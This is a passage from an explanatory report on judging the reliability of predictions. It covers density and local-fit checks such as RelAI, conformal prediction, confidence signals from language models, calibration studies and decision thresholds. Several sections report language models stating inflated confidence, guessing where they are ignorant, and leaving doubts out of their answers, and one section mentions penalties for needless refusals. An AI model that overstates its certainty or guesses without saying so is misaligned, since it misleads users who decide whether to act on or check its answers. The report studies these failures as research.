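RelAI, the software library mentioned in the first section, implements both principles without giving the user the training data, which may be confidential. Peracchio, Nicora and colleagues (2024) explain how it does this in *Evaluation of Predictive Reliability to Foster Trust in Artificial Intelligence*.

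For density, the developer trains an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. It learns to reconstruct cases like the training data, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar case. For a case with $n$ features $x_j$ and reconstruction $\hat x_j$, the error is

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_j-\hat x_j)^2$$

and the case fails if this exceeds a chosen threshold.

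To assess local fit, the developer creates many artificial cases by adding random noise to the training cases. The developer labels each one "reliable" if the original model was accurate enough on the training cases nearest to it, and "unreliable" otherwise. A second classifier, the proxy model, learns these labels and can then classify new cases as reliable or unreliable without the training data.

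In a simulation with two features, RelAI flagged 938 of 1,200 cases (78%) from an unfamiliar region. The original classifier's balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on the two classes, was 86% on the predictions RelAI called reliable and 68% on the rest. When a method based on the classifier's uncertainty was used instead of RelAI, the figures were 77% and 71%.

### RelAI on patients with multiple sclerosis

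The test on real patients is less convincing. Peracchio and colleagues trained a random forest to predict whether a patient's disability would worsen, using 193 patients diagnosed within 500 days. Of the 202 test patients, 165 had waited longer for a diagnosis. The researchers left this delay out of the inputs to both the classifier and the autoencoder, to see whether the density check could detect the shift from other features. They didn't test the local fit check on these patients.

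The density check rated 62 predictions reliable and 140 unreliable. The classifier did poorly on the test patients overall, but considerably better on the 62 whose predictions were rated reliable. Those patients had a median delay of 870 days, compared with 1,476 days for the others. Peracchio and colleagues take this as proof that the method can detect shifted cases.

The published quartiles suggest a weaker conclusion. A quarter of the 62 patients the check accepted had delays below about 563 days, so at most 16 were within the familiar 500 days and at least 46 came from the shifted group. Since 37 test patients had familiar delays, the check must have rejected at least 21 of them. Some may have been unusual in other ways. Another likely reason is that the researchers set the threshold at the largest reconstruction error among the training patients. The autoencoder had been trained on those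 patients for 10,000 rounds, so new patients of the same kind would tend to have larger errors.

The check also rejected all five patients who weren't white, and it accepted 46% of patients from towns but 10% of those from cities. A warning may be justified for under-represented patients, but they then get less use out of the model. The published version (Peracchio, Nicora and colleagues, 2025, in *RelAI*) again reports higher accuracy for reliable predictions and links reliability to sex, residence and eye symptoms.

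### A comparison of density and local fit methods

Correia, Paredes and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Methods for Pointwise Reliability*, compared five methods, not including RUE or RelAI, on one task. They used about 4,400 records from an Indonesian hospital and a logistic regression that predicted whether a patient needed inpatient care. The model was right 73% of the time. Each method gave every prediction a reliability score from 0 to 1.

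The best method multiplies three numbers: the number of training cases close to the patient (up to a limit), the share of those cases that have the predicted label, and the share for which the model makes the same prediction. The table shows results for outpatient care, the more common class, averaged over ten random splits with 442 test patients each.

| Method | Errors at scores of 0–0.1 | Errors at scores above 0.9 | Predictions scored above 0.9 |
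|---|---|---|---|
| Subtractive clustering | 30% | 24% | 25 |
| DBSCAN clustering | 28% | 26% | 63 |
| Number of close cases with the predicted label | 33% | 21% | 127 |
| Weighted vote of nearest cases | 36% | – | 0 |
| Density and local fit combined | 39% | 8% | 25 |

The two clustering methods barely separated right from wrong predictions, probably because finding many similar cases is of little use if half of them turned out differently. The combined method separated them much better. In one split, predictions in the top band of the model's own probabilities still had an error rate of about 20%, so the combined score seems to add information beyond those probabilities.

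An error rate of 8% is still high for predictions scored above 0.9, and only about 25 predictions scored that high. For inpatient care, the combined method made no errors in the top band, but that band contained only about one prediction per split. The results come from a single dataset with a weak classifier, and Correia and colleagues note that the results depend on how the distance threshold is set.

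### Conformal prediction

Unlike the scores described so far, conformal prediction comes with a guarantee, but the guarantee is about a set of labels. The method needs a model, a chosen error rate $\alpha$, and some labelled cases that the model wasn't trained on. Suppose a bank has ten such cases, each one a borrower, and sets $\alpha$ to 20%.

1. The bank scores each borrower as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If a borrower repaid and the model had given that a 72% chance, the score is 0.28.
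2. It sorts the scores: 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20, 0.28, 0.35, 0.45, 0.62, 0.81.
3. It finds position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ on the list, where the brackets mean rounding up. With $n = 10$ this is 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, rounded up to 9. The ninth score, 0.62, becomes the threshold.
4. For a new applicant, it keeps every outcome whose score would be at most 0.62, which means every outcome with a probability of at least 38%.

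An applicant with a 30% risk of default gets the set {repay}. At a 45% risk, both outcomes pass, so the set is {repay, default}, which doesn't help the bank choose between them. If the bank accepted an error rate of 30%, the threshold would be the eighth score, 0.45, and each outcome would need a probability of at least 55%. An applicant with a 48% risk would then get an empty set. At an error rate of 5%, the formula calls for the eleventh score, but there are only ten, so the bank would have to give everyone both outcomes. It needs at least 19 borrowers for that error rate.

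The guarantee, known as coverage, is that the set $C(X)$ contains the true outcome $Y$ with at least the chosen probability:

$$\mathbb{P}\bigl(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha$$

If the new applicant comes from the same source as the ten borrowers, his score is equally likely to take any of the 11 places in the ranking, so the chance that it falls in the first nine is 9/11, or 82%. This is true no matter how bad the model is, though a bad model will produce many sets that contain both outcomes.

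The condition is exchangeability, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information. *Disease phenotype prediction in multiple sclerosis* calls this the only requirement and adds that all standard learning algorithms already require it. That is true but offers little reassurance, because new patients may still differ from earlier ones.

### Coverage on average and coverage for one person

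Coverage is an average over cases. If 900 of 1,000 applicants are employees with 95% coverage and 100 are self-employed with 45% coverage, overall coverage is 90%. A self-employed applicant told that the bank's sets are right 90% of the time would be badly misinformed.

*Conformal prediction enables disease course prediction and allows individualized diagnostic uncertainty* (Parakkal Sreenivasan, Vaivade and colleagues, 2025) describes a model, tested on Swedish records of multiple sclerosis, that classifies patients at each hospital visit as having either the relapsing form of the disease or the later, progressive form. With an accepted error rate of 7%, the prediction sets were wrong at 7.3% of 28,323 test visits, but the errors were concentrated in a small share of patients. Of the 3,595 patients, 118 accounted for 57% of the visits wrongly labelled progressive, and 40 accounted for 55%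 of those wrongly labelled relapsing.

Some of these may not be errors. Doctors typically recognise the progressive form about three years late, and for most of the 118 patients the model may have detected the change before the registry recorded it. Other patients had severe disability left over from relapses, which the model misclassified as progression.

The sets also gave few warnings, because Parakkal Sreenivasan and colleagues chose the error rate that gave the most correct single labels. Only 150 visits, about 0.5%, received both labels, and none received an empty set. A lower error rate would have produced more double labels, but single labels are then wrong more often than the overall error rate. Suppose a bank accepts a 10% error rate across 1,000 applicants, and half of the sets contain both outcomes. Those 500 sets can't be wrong, so all 100 errors fall among the 500 single-outcome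 sets, and 20% of those are wrong.

Ideally, a method would guarantee 90% coverage for each possible applicant. Vladimir Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, showed that no useful method can do this without further assumptions about the data. If features such as salary are recorded finely enough, no past borrower matches the applicant exactly, so a lender can't rule out from its records that people exactly like him behave differently from people with similar features. To guarantee 90% coverage for each applicant whatever the truth may be, a method has to include each possible outcome at least 90% of the time for practically everyone.

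The bank can still get a guarantee for groups it chooses in advance by computing a separate threshold for each one. Employees and self-employed people would then each have 90% coverage, provided the bank has enough labelled cases from both, though this would still be an average within each group.

### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs | Under distribution shift |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | The model's probabilities and labelled cases | Loses its effect and can make calibration worse |
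| Ensemble | Training data and several training runs | Better calibrated than a single model in image tests |
| RUE | The model's gradients and Hessian, and training data | Not tested by Schulam and Saria, who used random splits |
| Autoencoder (density) | Training data without labels | Can flag a shift that shows in the recorded features |
| Proxy model (local fit) | Labelled training data and the model's predictions | Has to guess where there are no similar cases |
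| Conformal prediction | The model's outputs and labelled cases | Loses its guarantee |

An outside auditor who can query the model and has labelled cases could use temperature scaling or conformal prediction. The other methods need training data at some stage, so in practice the developer has to prepare them. But once the developer has built RelAI's autoencoder and proxy model, a hospital can run them without access to the original patients' data.

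A density check is the natural choice when the main worry is shift, but it only covers what the bank records. If the application form doesn't ask about self-employment and nothing else on it reveals this, a self-employed applicant will look like any other customer. The check can also flag an unusual applicant whose prediction is correct. It won't help with a type of borrower that is common in the training data but still predicted poorly. For that, the bank needs a local fit check or labelled cases from that group.

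## How far can a language model's own confidence be trusted?

A patient reading a chatbot's diagnosis can't use most of the methods a bank can apply to its risk model, because she has no training data or labelled cases and the answer is free text instead of one of a few classes. She needs a sign of reliability from the chatbot itself. Researchers get confidence signals from a language model in four ways: from its token probabilities, the confidence it states when asked, agreement among its repeated answers, and its internal states.

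### Four confidence signals

Token probabilities are easiest to use when the whole answer is one token, as in a multiple-choice question. Suppose a model gives the options A to D probabilities of 0.60, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, and spreads the remaining 0.20 over other tokens, such as "The". *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) divides each option's probability by the total for all the options. The total here is 0.80, so A gets 75%.

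The probability a model assigns to a longer answer depends heavily on the wording. One way to avoid this is to show the model the question and the answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and read the probability of the token "true", which researchers call P(True).

Many current models also reason in writing before they answer, which distorts the probability of the final token. Once the reasoning includes a sentence like "therefore the answer should be C", the letter C is very likely to follow, whether or not the reasoning was sound. Michael and colleagues had planned to measure how well token probabilities were calibrated against the truth, but moved the comparison to an appendix because of this problem.

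Verbalized confidence is the confidence a model states when the user asks for it, for example as a percentage. The model generates that percentage the way it generates any other text, so it need not match the token probabilities.

The third signal, agreement among repeated answers, takes more work. A patient might ask the same question ten times and get ten differently worded answers, some of which mean the same thing. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings:

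1. Ask the question $K$ times, with enough randomness in the software's choice of tokens that the answers can differ.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A second language model usually makes this judgement.
3. Compute the share $p_k$ of answers in each of the $M$ groups.
4. Combine the shares into one number:

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{M} p_k \ln p_k$$

Suppose seven of the ten answers say "tension headache", two say "migraine" and one says "sinusitis". The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so

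$$H = 0.7 \times 0.357 + 0.2 \times 1.609 + 0.1 \times 2.303 \approx 0.80$$

If all ten answers agreed, the entropy would be 0, and if all ten differed, it would be $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. *HalluScan* (2026) divides the entropy by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, and in this example the score is 0.35.

The result depends on the grouping. If two of the seven answers said "chronic tension headache", they would imply "tension headache", but "tension headache" would not imply them, so a strict grouping would split the seven into five and two. The entropy would rise to 1.22, even though the difference might not matter to the patient. Semantic entropy can also miss errors, since it is 0 if the model gives the same wrong answer ten times. *Semantic Energy* (2025) notes that semantic entropy fails in some situations.

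A probe is a small model that predicts, from the language model's internal states, whether its answer will be correct. These states are long lists of numbers that the model computes at each layer as it processes text. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, built theirs as follows:

1. Ask the model each question 50 times and record the share of correct answers.
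2. Save the internal state at the end of the question, before the model starts to answer.
3. Fit a weight for each number in that state, so that the weighted sum predicts the share of correct answers.
4. For a new question, compute the weighted sum.

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains probes to predict semantic entropy from a single answer, so the model doesn't have to generate ten.

| Signal | What it requires | Can an ordinary chatbot user get it? |
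|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Software access that returns them | Usually not |
| Verbalized confidence | A request for a percentage | Yes |
| Agreement among answers | Several fresh answers, grouped by meaning | Yes, by asking again in new chats |
| Probe | The model's internal states and questions with known answers | No |

Even programmers who pay for access often can't get token probabilities from commercial models. One version of semantic entropy weights each answer by its token probabilities, but the version above only counts answers. *ShED-HD* (2025) describes the counting version as compatible with black-box models, whose internals the user can't see. A patient can count the answers by hand, although few people will ask a chatbot the same question ten times.

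### No signal is always the best

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) compared all four signals on one small open model, Gemma 3 4B, using 1,000 trivia questions. The model answered 57% of the questions correctly but stated near-maximum confidence on 98%. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, barely above the 0.5 expected from a coin flip. A measure based on first-token probabilities reached 0.70, and probes of the model's internal state ranged from 0.62 to 0.84, depending on where in the model they read it.

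Repeated answers reached 0.999, but Cacioli got that figure by counting how many of ten answers were correct, which requires the answer key. A user can only see how many answers agree. On a separate set of 2,000 questions, the model was right all ten times on 48% and wrong all ten times on 36%. If the wrong answers to a question agreed with one another, repeating it would make a user more confident in a mistake.

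Stated confidence does better in other studies. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that, for models tuned to follow instructions, asking for confidence can work better than reading token probabilities. Michael and colleagues compared the two methods on GPT-4o and two Llama models and found similar calibration errors, with stated confidence often slightly better. But they had the models reason before answering, which probably biased the comparison against token probabilities.

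Calibration also depends on the language. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on a multiple-choice exam in English and in African languages. Stated confidence and token probabilities had about the same calibration error in English. In the African languages, the error was 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.43 for token probabilities, both of which are very large. Someone who has found a chatbot's percentages useful in English therefore can't assume they mean the same in Hausa or Swahili.

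### Stated confidence is least reliable on hard questions

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They fixed their main analyses in advance and used six sets of questions, from science trivia to law school logic puzzles. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy averaged 79%.

That average hides that the models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern long known from studies of people as the hard-easy effect. To measure this, the researchers created a task with a true probability they could compute. The model is told a person's sex and an age the person reached, guesses the age at death, and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the true age. US life tables then give the actual chance.

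| Margin around the guess | Average stated confidence | Actual chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34% | 10% |
| 20 years | 81% | 92% |

The models lowered their confidence on the harder version, but not nearly enough. Michael and colleagues argue that much of the effect comes from confidence being a noisy signal of accuracy. If confidence responds only partly to difficulty, it must be too high where accuracy is very low and too low where accuracy is very high.

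Models that reason before answering did much better on this task. Their average calibration error was 0.04, compared with 0.15 for the ordinary chat models, and their stated confidence correlated at 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48. However, the task is unusual because the difficulty is obvious from the question. Guessing an age at death to within a year is clearly nearly impossible, whereas a patient's question about a drug interaction may look easy and be hard.

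The researchers also dropped 54 responses in which a model hedged with phrases such as "maybe", and kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable form. This left 86 of the 230 logic puzzles. The models may therefore appear slightly more confident than they were.

### What Confidence Bench measured

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, gave 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 multiple-choice questions that had never been published. A quarter of them involved spatial reasoning, a quarter exact calculations, and a quarter single words from well-known books. The remaining 50 were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model answered every question three times and stated a probability each time.

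The researchers scored the models with the Brier score, where lower is better. Someone who guesses at random among four options and reports 25% confidence can expect a score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, about what a model would get if it always reported 95% confidence and was wrong 40% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both scoring 0.103.

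ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is not the best calibrated, a title they give to Claude Opus 4.6. But with both scores reported as 0.103, the comparison doesn't support much. The Brier score also rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so it can't settle which model is better calibrated.

A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got 70.5% right, against 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, yet scored 0.105, almost the same as the model. Someone who is right 70.5% of the time and always reports 70.5% confidence would score a worse 0.208, so the volunteer's confidence must have separated right answers from wrong ones very well. This was only one person, so the result is weak evidence about people in general.

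Not every model in this test was overconfident. Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident on all four types of question. On the unanswerable ones, strong models typically stated 25% confidence but were right far more often. More reasoning also seemed to help. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to about 0.12 at the two higher settings.

### Where high confidence didn't help

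Models' stated confidence was of almost no use for judging whether their answers were right in *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on predicting the results of 405 real experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. All the experiments came from papers published after March 2025, and the models couldn't search the web. The models were right 14% to 26% of the time, while human experts were right about 20% of the time. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 5, but their accuracy stayed at about 20% whatever rating they gave.

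The experts also rated how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they considered infeasible to about 80% on those they considered most feasible. Their separate ratings of confidence in their answers also rose with their accuracy. The models, too, were more accurate on the questions that the experts considered feasible. A scientist's own sense of whether a question can be answered without an experiment may therefore be a better guide to whether to rely on a model's prediction than the model's confidence.

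Newer models have the same weakness on another task. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 9,852 texts, most written by language models. The models checked for five types of hallucination, including false facts, contradictions and claims that the source material doesn't support. Five were decision models, which return a probability for each of a few fixed verdicts instead of writing text. The sixth, gpt-6-sol, is a general-purpose language model that stated its own probabilities.

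| Model | Decisions at confidence 0.9 or above | Share of all its errors made at that level |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-sol | 88% | 69% |
| gpt-6-luna | 65% | 47% |
| The other four | 25% for the lowest | 10–30% |

A user who checked only gpt-6-sol's verdicts with confidence below 0.9 would have missed 69% of its errors. Those verdicts were still roughly three times as likely to be wrong as the rest, since they made up 12% of the decisions and contained 31% of the errors. The confidence of the five decision models separated right from wrong verdicts moderately well, with average AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.73. Comparisons between gpt-6-sol and the others need some care because stated percentages and label probabilities are different signals.

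Liu and colleagues also found that, among the decision models, the dataset accounted for 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the choice of model for only 15%. This fits the hard-easy effect. It also means that a model's calibration on one task is weak evidence of its calibration on another.

### A "confidence" field may contain no new information

Some software displays a number labelled "confidence" next to the output. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) examined how Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, produces this number for decision models. Ollama simply computed it from the class probabilities, and the formula had changed between two releases. In version 0.40.13, with $K$ classes and probabilities $p_k$, it was

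$$c_{\text{old}} = 1 + \frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

and in version 0.40.16 it was

$$c_{\text{new}} = \frac{\max_k p_k - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}$$

The old and new confidence formulas both give 0 when all classes are equally likely and 1 when one class is certain. Neither score is the probability that the prediction is correct. With two classes at 75% and 25%, the old formula gives 0.19 and the new one 0.50. In Delaunay's example, a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043. The old formula gives 0.632 and the new one 0.844. If a hospital sent every case scoring below 0.7 to a nurse, this case would no longer reach her after the update, even though the model and its probabilities had not changed.

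For a fixed number of classes, the new field ranks predictions exactly as the top probability does, so it adds no information. It can also mislead when someone merges classes afterwards. If the probabilities are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 and the user combines the last two classes, the combined class has a probability of 0.60, but the field still shows 0.10, computed from the original 0.40. Delaunay tested only Ollama, and other services may compute their figure differently. Anyone who sets a threshold on such a field should find out how the service computes it and check again after each update.

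### Why models are too sure

Language models may guess instead of admitting ignorance because of how they are graded. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare them to students who guess on an exam. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so developers who optimise their models for such tests teach them to guess. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the average score only when the guess was more likely right than wrong. Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the main existing tests, because adding a few new ones for hallucination would leave the incentive to guess in place.

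This explains why models answer when they should decline, but not why they state 90% when asked how confident they are. A model could guess and still report 20%. Inflated percentages probably come partly from preference training, in which developers train the model to produce the kind of answer that people prefer when comparing several. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so the training rewards sounding sure.

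*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured the effect of this later training by comparing six open models before and after instruction tuning, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On a general knowledge exam, tuning and the chat format together raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points but increased the calibration error of the token probabilities by 16 points. Tuning caused about 13 of those 16 points, and the chat format caused the rest. The increase in calibration error ranged from about 5 points for the largest Llama model to 36 points for the smallest Gemma model. Instruction tuning usually includes other steps besides preference training, so the comparison can't show how much each step contributes.

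The same study found that models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. The researchers asked each model how likely an answer to a question was to be correct, placing the answer either in the model's earlier reply or in the user's message. Confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how they asked. They suggest presenting the answer as the user's, which a chatbot user can do by pasting it into a new conversation as her own suggestion and asking how likely it is to be correct.

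This takes little effort to try, but the tests may overstate its benefit. They covered all four options of each question, only one of which was correct. When three quarters of the answers are wrong, almost anything that lowers confidence improves calibration. In normal use, people ask about the answer the model chose, which in these tests was right 58% to 83% of the time, so lowering confidence would help less.

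Miao and Ungar offer a different explanation, that a model's internal states contain information about accuracy that its stated percentage does not reflect. They trained one probe to predict accuracy and another to predict stated confidence. Each probe is a list of weights that can be treated as a direction, and cosine similarity measures how closely two directions match, from 1 (the same) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite). In Qwen2.5-7B, the model they analysed most closely, the similarity stayed below 0.04, so the internal signal for a likely correct answer was almost unrelated to the signal for high stated confidence.

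When the model solved a problem and rated its confidence in the same response, the corresponding directions even pointed against each other, with a similarity as low as −0.63. Asking for confidence in a separate step might therefore help, but this may not apply to stronger models, since Miao and Ungar tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. When Michael and colleagues had reasoning models answer and rate themselves in one response, the ratings tracked the truth closely. Miao and Ungar also reduced calibration errors to between a quarter and a seventh of their original size by adjusting the internal states so that the stated confidence followed the probe, which requires access to those states.

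### Training a model to state honest probabilities

Developers can also train the model itself to report better percentages. They need a reward that is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right, which statisticians call a proper scoring rule. The Brier score is one. Let $p$ be the chance that an answer is correct, $c$ the stated confidence, and $Z$ the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The expected penalty is

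$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(c - Z)^2\bigr] = p(1-p) + (c-p)^2$$

The second term is zero only when $c = p$. If an answer has a 60% chance of being correct, stating 60% confidence gives an average penalty of 0.24, and stating 90% gives 0.33.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, study several training methods of this kind. One of them, RLCR, gives each response the reward

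$$R = Z - (c - Z)^2$$

The reward is 0.99 for a correct answer at 90% confidence, −0.81 for a wrong answer at 90%, and −0.04 for a wrong answer at 20%. If the model's stated confidence $p$ matches its chance of being right, its expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This increases with $p$, so the model still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. But it is never negative, so the reward only teaches the model to attach a low percentage to a guess, not to avoid guessing. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* points out that a model can have a good calibration score and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never changes what it writes.

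Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and tested it on eight mathematics benchmarks and eight unfamiliar ones, mostly general knowledge and reading comprehension.

| Training | Calibration error, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | Calibration error, other | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 0.72 | 47% | 0.66 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 32% | 0.73 | 52% | 0.64 |
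| RLCR | 14% | 0.82 | 31% | 0.69 |
| Fine-tuning on confidence, then RLCR | 9% | 0.86 | 18% | 0.71 |

Rewarding the model only for correct answers barely improved its calibration on mathematics and worsened it elsewhere. Adding the Brier term to the reward cut calibration error on mathematics by more than half. But on unfamiliar questions, the model's confidence differed from its accuracy by 31 points on average, and even the best version in the table had a gap of 18 points.

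One reason is that the model starts with very few different percentages to learn from. Before this training, the three models that Wang and colleagues examined stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model actually produces. If $\pi_i$ is how often the model states the percentage $c_i$, $u_i$ is the average reward for stating it and $J$ is the average reward overall, the training signal for that percentage is

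$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

If a model states a particular confidence percentage in only one response out of a thousand, that percentage gets a training signal a thousandth as strong as it otherwise would, even if it fits the question well. After RLCR, the model still stated one of a few high confidence values most of the time. Its accuracy was 39% lower on a hard mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 10% lower.

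The method in the last row of the table addresses this problem by first showing the model examples with a wide range of percentages. The developer samples 50 responses to each question and gives each response a target halfway between the share of correct responses and its own result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are correct, correct responses get a target of 80% and wrong ones 30%, so the average target is 60%, the same as the share of correct responses. The developer then chooses the same number of examples for each target, so that low percentages are no longer rare. All five reinforcement learning methods in the study had lower calibration errors after this step, both on mathematics and on unfamiliar questions. Without reinforcement learning, the step lowered the AUROC on unfamiliar questions from 0.66 to 0.61.

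Cacioli ran into the same problem in a different way. Following a plan he had set in advance, he fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on confidence percentages derived from ten repeated answers, using only questions where the model's most common answer was correct. Nearly all the targets were therefore high, and the model learned to state high confidence for everything. The AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51, and accuracy dropped by almost 8 percentage points.

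When Cacioli added the questions the model usually got wrong, the AUROC rose to 0.77. This second run wasn't part of the original plan and still needs replication. The model also almost always stated either 95% or 5%. Answers at 95% were right 77% of the time, and answers at 5% were right 22% of the time. A user could learn to treat them as "probably right" and "probably wrong", but would be misled by taking the numbers literally. Accuracy on trivia questions again fell by more than 7 points.

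### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists "Express uncertainty" as a guideline, the rank that other instructions override most easily, and places the rules against lying and factual errors one level higher. A user who asks for a short answer without caveats may therefore get one that leaves out the model's doubts. OpenAI keeps revising the document, so the ranking may change.

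In March 2026 OpenAI introduced tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026) say in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* that the Spec also covers honesty and factuality. Such tests can show whether a model mentions its doubts when the Spec calls for it, but they don't by themselves establish that the model is well calibrated. If a model adds "I may be wrong" to every answer, the phrase doesn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

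A basic test of calibration doesn't require many queries; ffrench-Constant and colleagues needed only 600 per model. Whoever runs one should state which confidence signal it covers, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend, because a good result for token probabilities may not carry over to the percentages that a chatbot user reads.

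## When should a person act on an output, check it or set it aside?

Whether a patient should act on a chatbot's answer, check it or set it aside depends on how likely it is to be right, what she gains if it is right, what she loses if it is wrong, and how easily she can check it. An 85% chance of being right may be high enough for picking a sunscreen but far too low for changing the dose of a heart drug.

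### Acting or setting aside

Let $p$ be the probability that the output is right. Suppose acting on a right output gains $B$, acting on a wrong one loses $C$, and setting the output aside changes nothing. Acting then yields on average

$$pB - (1-p)C$$

which is positive when

$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

With $B = 100$ and $C = 900$, the threshold is 0.90. The person only needs to know whether $p$ is above or below 0.90. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* uses the same fraction to decide when a doctor should treat a patient who may be ill.

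Both amounts compare acting with not acting. *The threshold model revisited* lists four outcomes for the doctor: an ill or a healthy patient, with or without treatment. Compared with no treatment, treatment leaves the ill patient better off by $B$ and the healthy patient worse off by $C$.

Setting an output aside can also cause a loss. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) penalizes needless refusals, because a user whose question a chatbot declines may have to turn to customer support. If setting an output aside causes a loss of $D$, the threshold falls to $(C-D)/(B+C)$. In the paper's standard setting, the penalty for a needless refusal is twice the gain from a right answer, so $D$ would be 200 here and the threshold 0.70. The examples below keep $D$ at zero.

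### Adding a check

Now suppose a check costs $k$ and shows whether the output is right. A person who checks acts only if it is right, which yields $pB - k$ on average. Checking is better than setting the output aside at once if $p > k/B$, and better than acting unchecked if the expected loss it prevents, $(1-p)C$, is larger than $k$, which means $p < 1 - k/C$. With $k = 30$, she should act unchecked if $p$ is above about 0.967, check if it is between 0.30 and 0.967, and set the output aside if it is below 0.30.

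| Chance of being right | Act unchecked | Check first | Set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −700 | −10 | 0 |
| 0.54 | −360 | 24 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 90 | 69 | 0 |

If the check cost more than $BC/(B+C)$, which is 90 here, it would never be worth making. If she can make only a few checks, she should spend them on outputs near 0.90, where checking is worth 60 more than the next best choice. She would find more errors by checking the least certain outputs, but she would have set most of those outputs aside anyway.

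Pauker and Kassirer derived the same three zones for doctors in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980): withhold treatment, test first, or treat without testing. Their thresholds also allow for tests that are unreliable or risky. If the 30-point check catches only half of the wrong outputs but never rejects a right one, it is worth making only when the probability that the output is right is between about 0.873 and 0.933. Below that range, the errors it misses would do too much harm, and above it, there are too few errors to find.

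### What overconfidence costs

Suppose a model states 98% confidence, but its answers at that level are right only 85% of the time. The user acts without checking because 0.98 is above 0.967. She expects to gain 80 on average and in fact loses 50:

$$0.85 \times 100 - 0.15 \times 900 = -50$$

Checking would have yielded 85 − 30 = 55. Her trust in the stated figure therefore costs her 105 per decision.

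The opposite mistake does much less harm. If the model's stated confidence is 85% but its answers are right 98% of the time, she makes a check she didn't need and gets 68 on average instead of 80. With stakes like these, someone unsure whether a model is overconfident should check. If she has a record of how often its "98%" answers were right, she should use that frequency as $p$ instead of the stated number.

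### Setting the cutoff in advance

A bank with thousands of applications can't weigh each output by hand, but it can decide in advance to use the model's prediction when confidence is above a cutoff and to abstain otherwise. Researchers call this selective prediction. Chow derived the best cutoff in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). If an error counts as a loss of 1 and an abstention as a loss of $c$, Chow's rule is to accept a prediction only when its probability of being right is above $1 - c$. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of $c = 0.2$, where a two-class model predicts "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 80%, predicts "no" when it is below 20%, and abstains in between.

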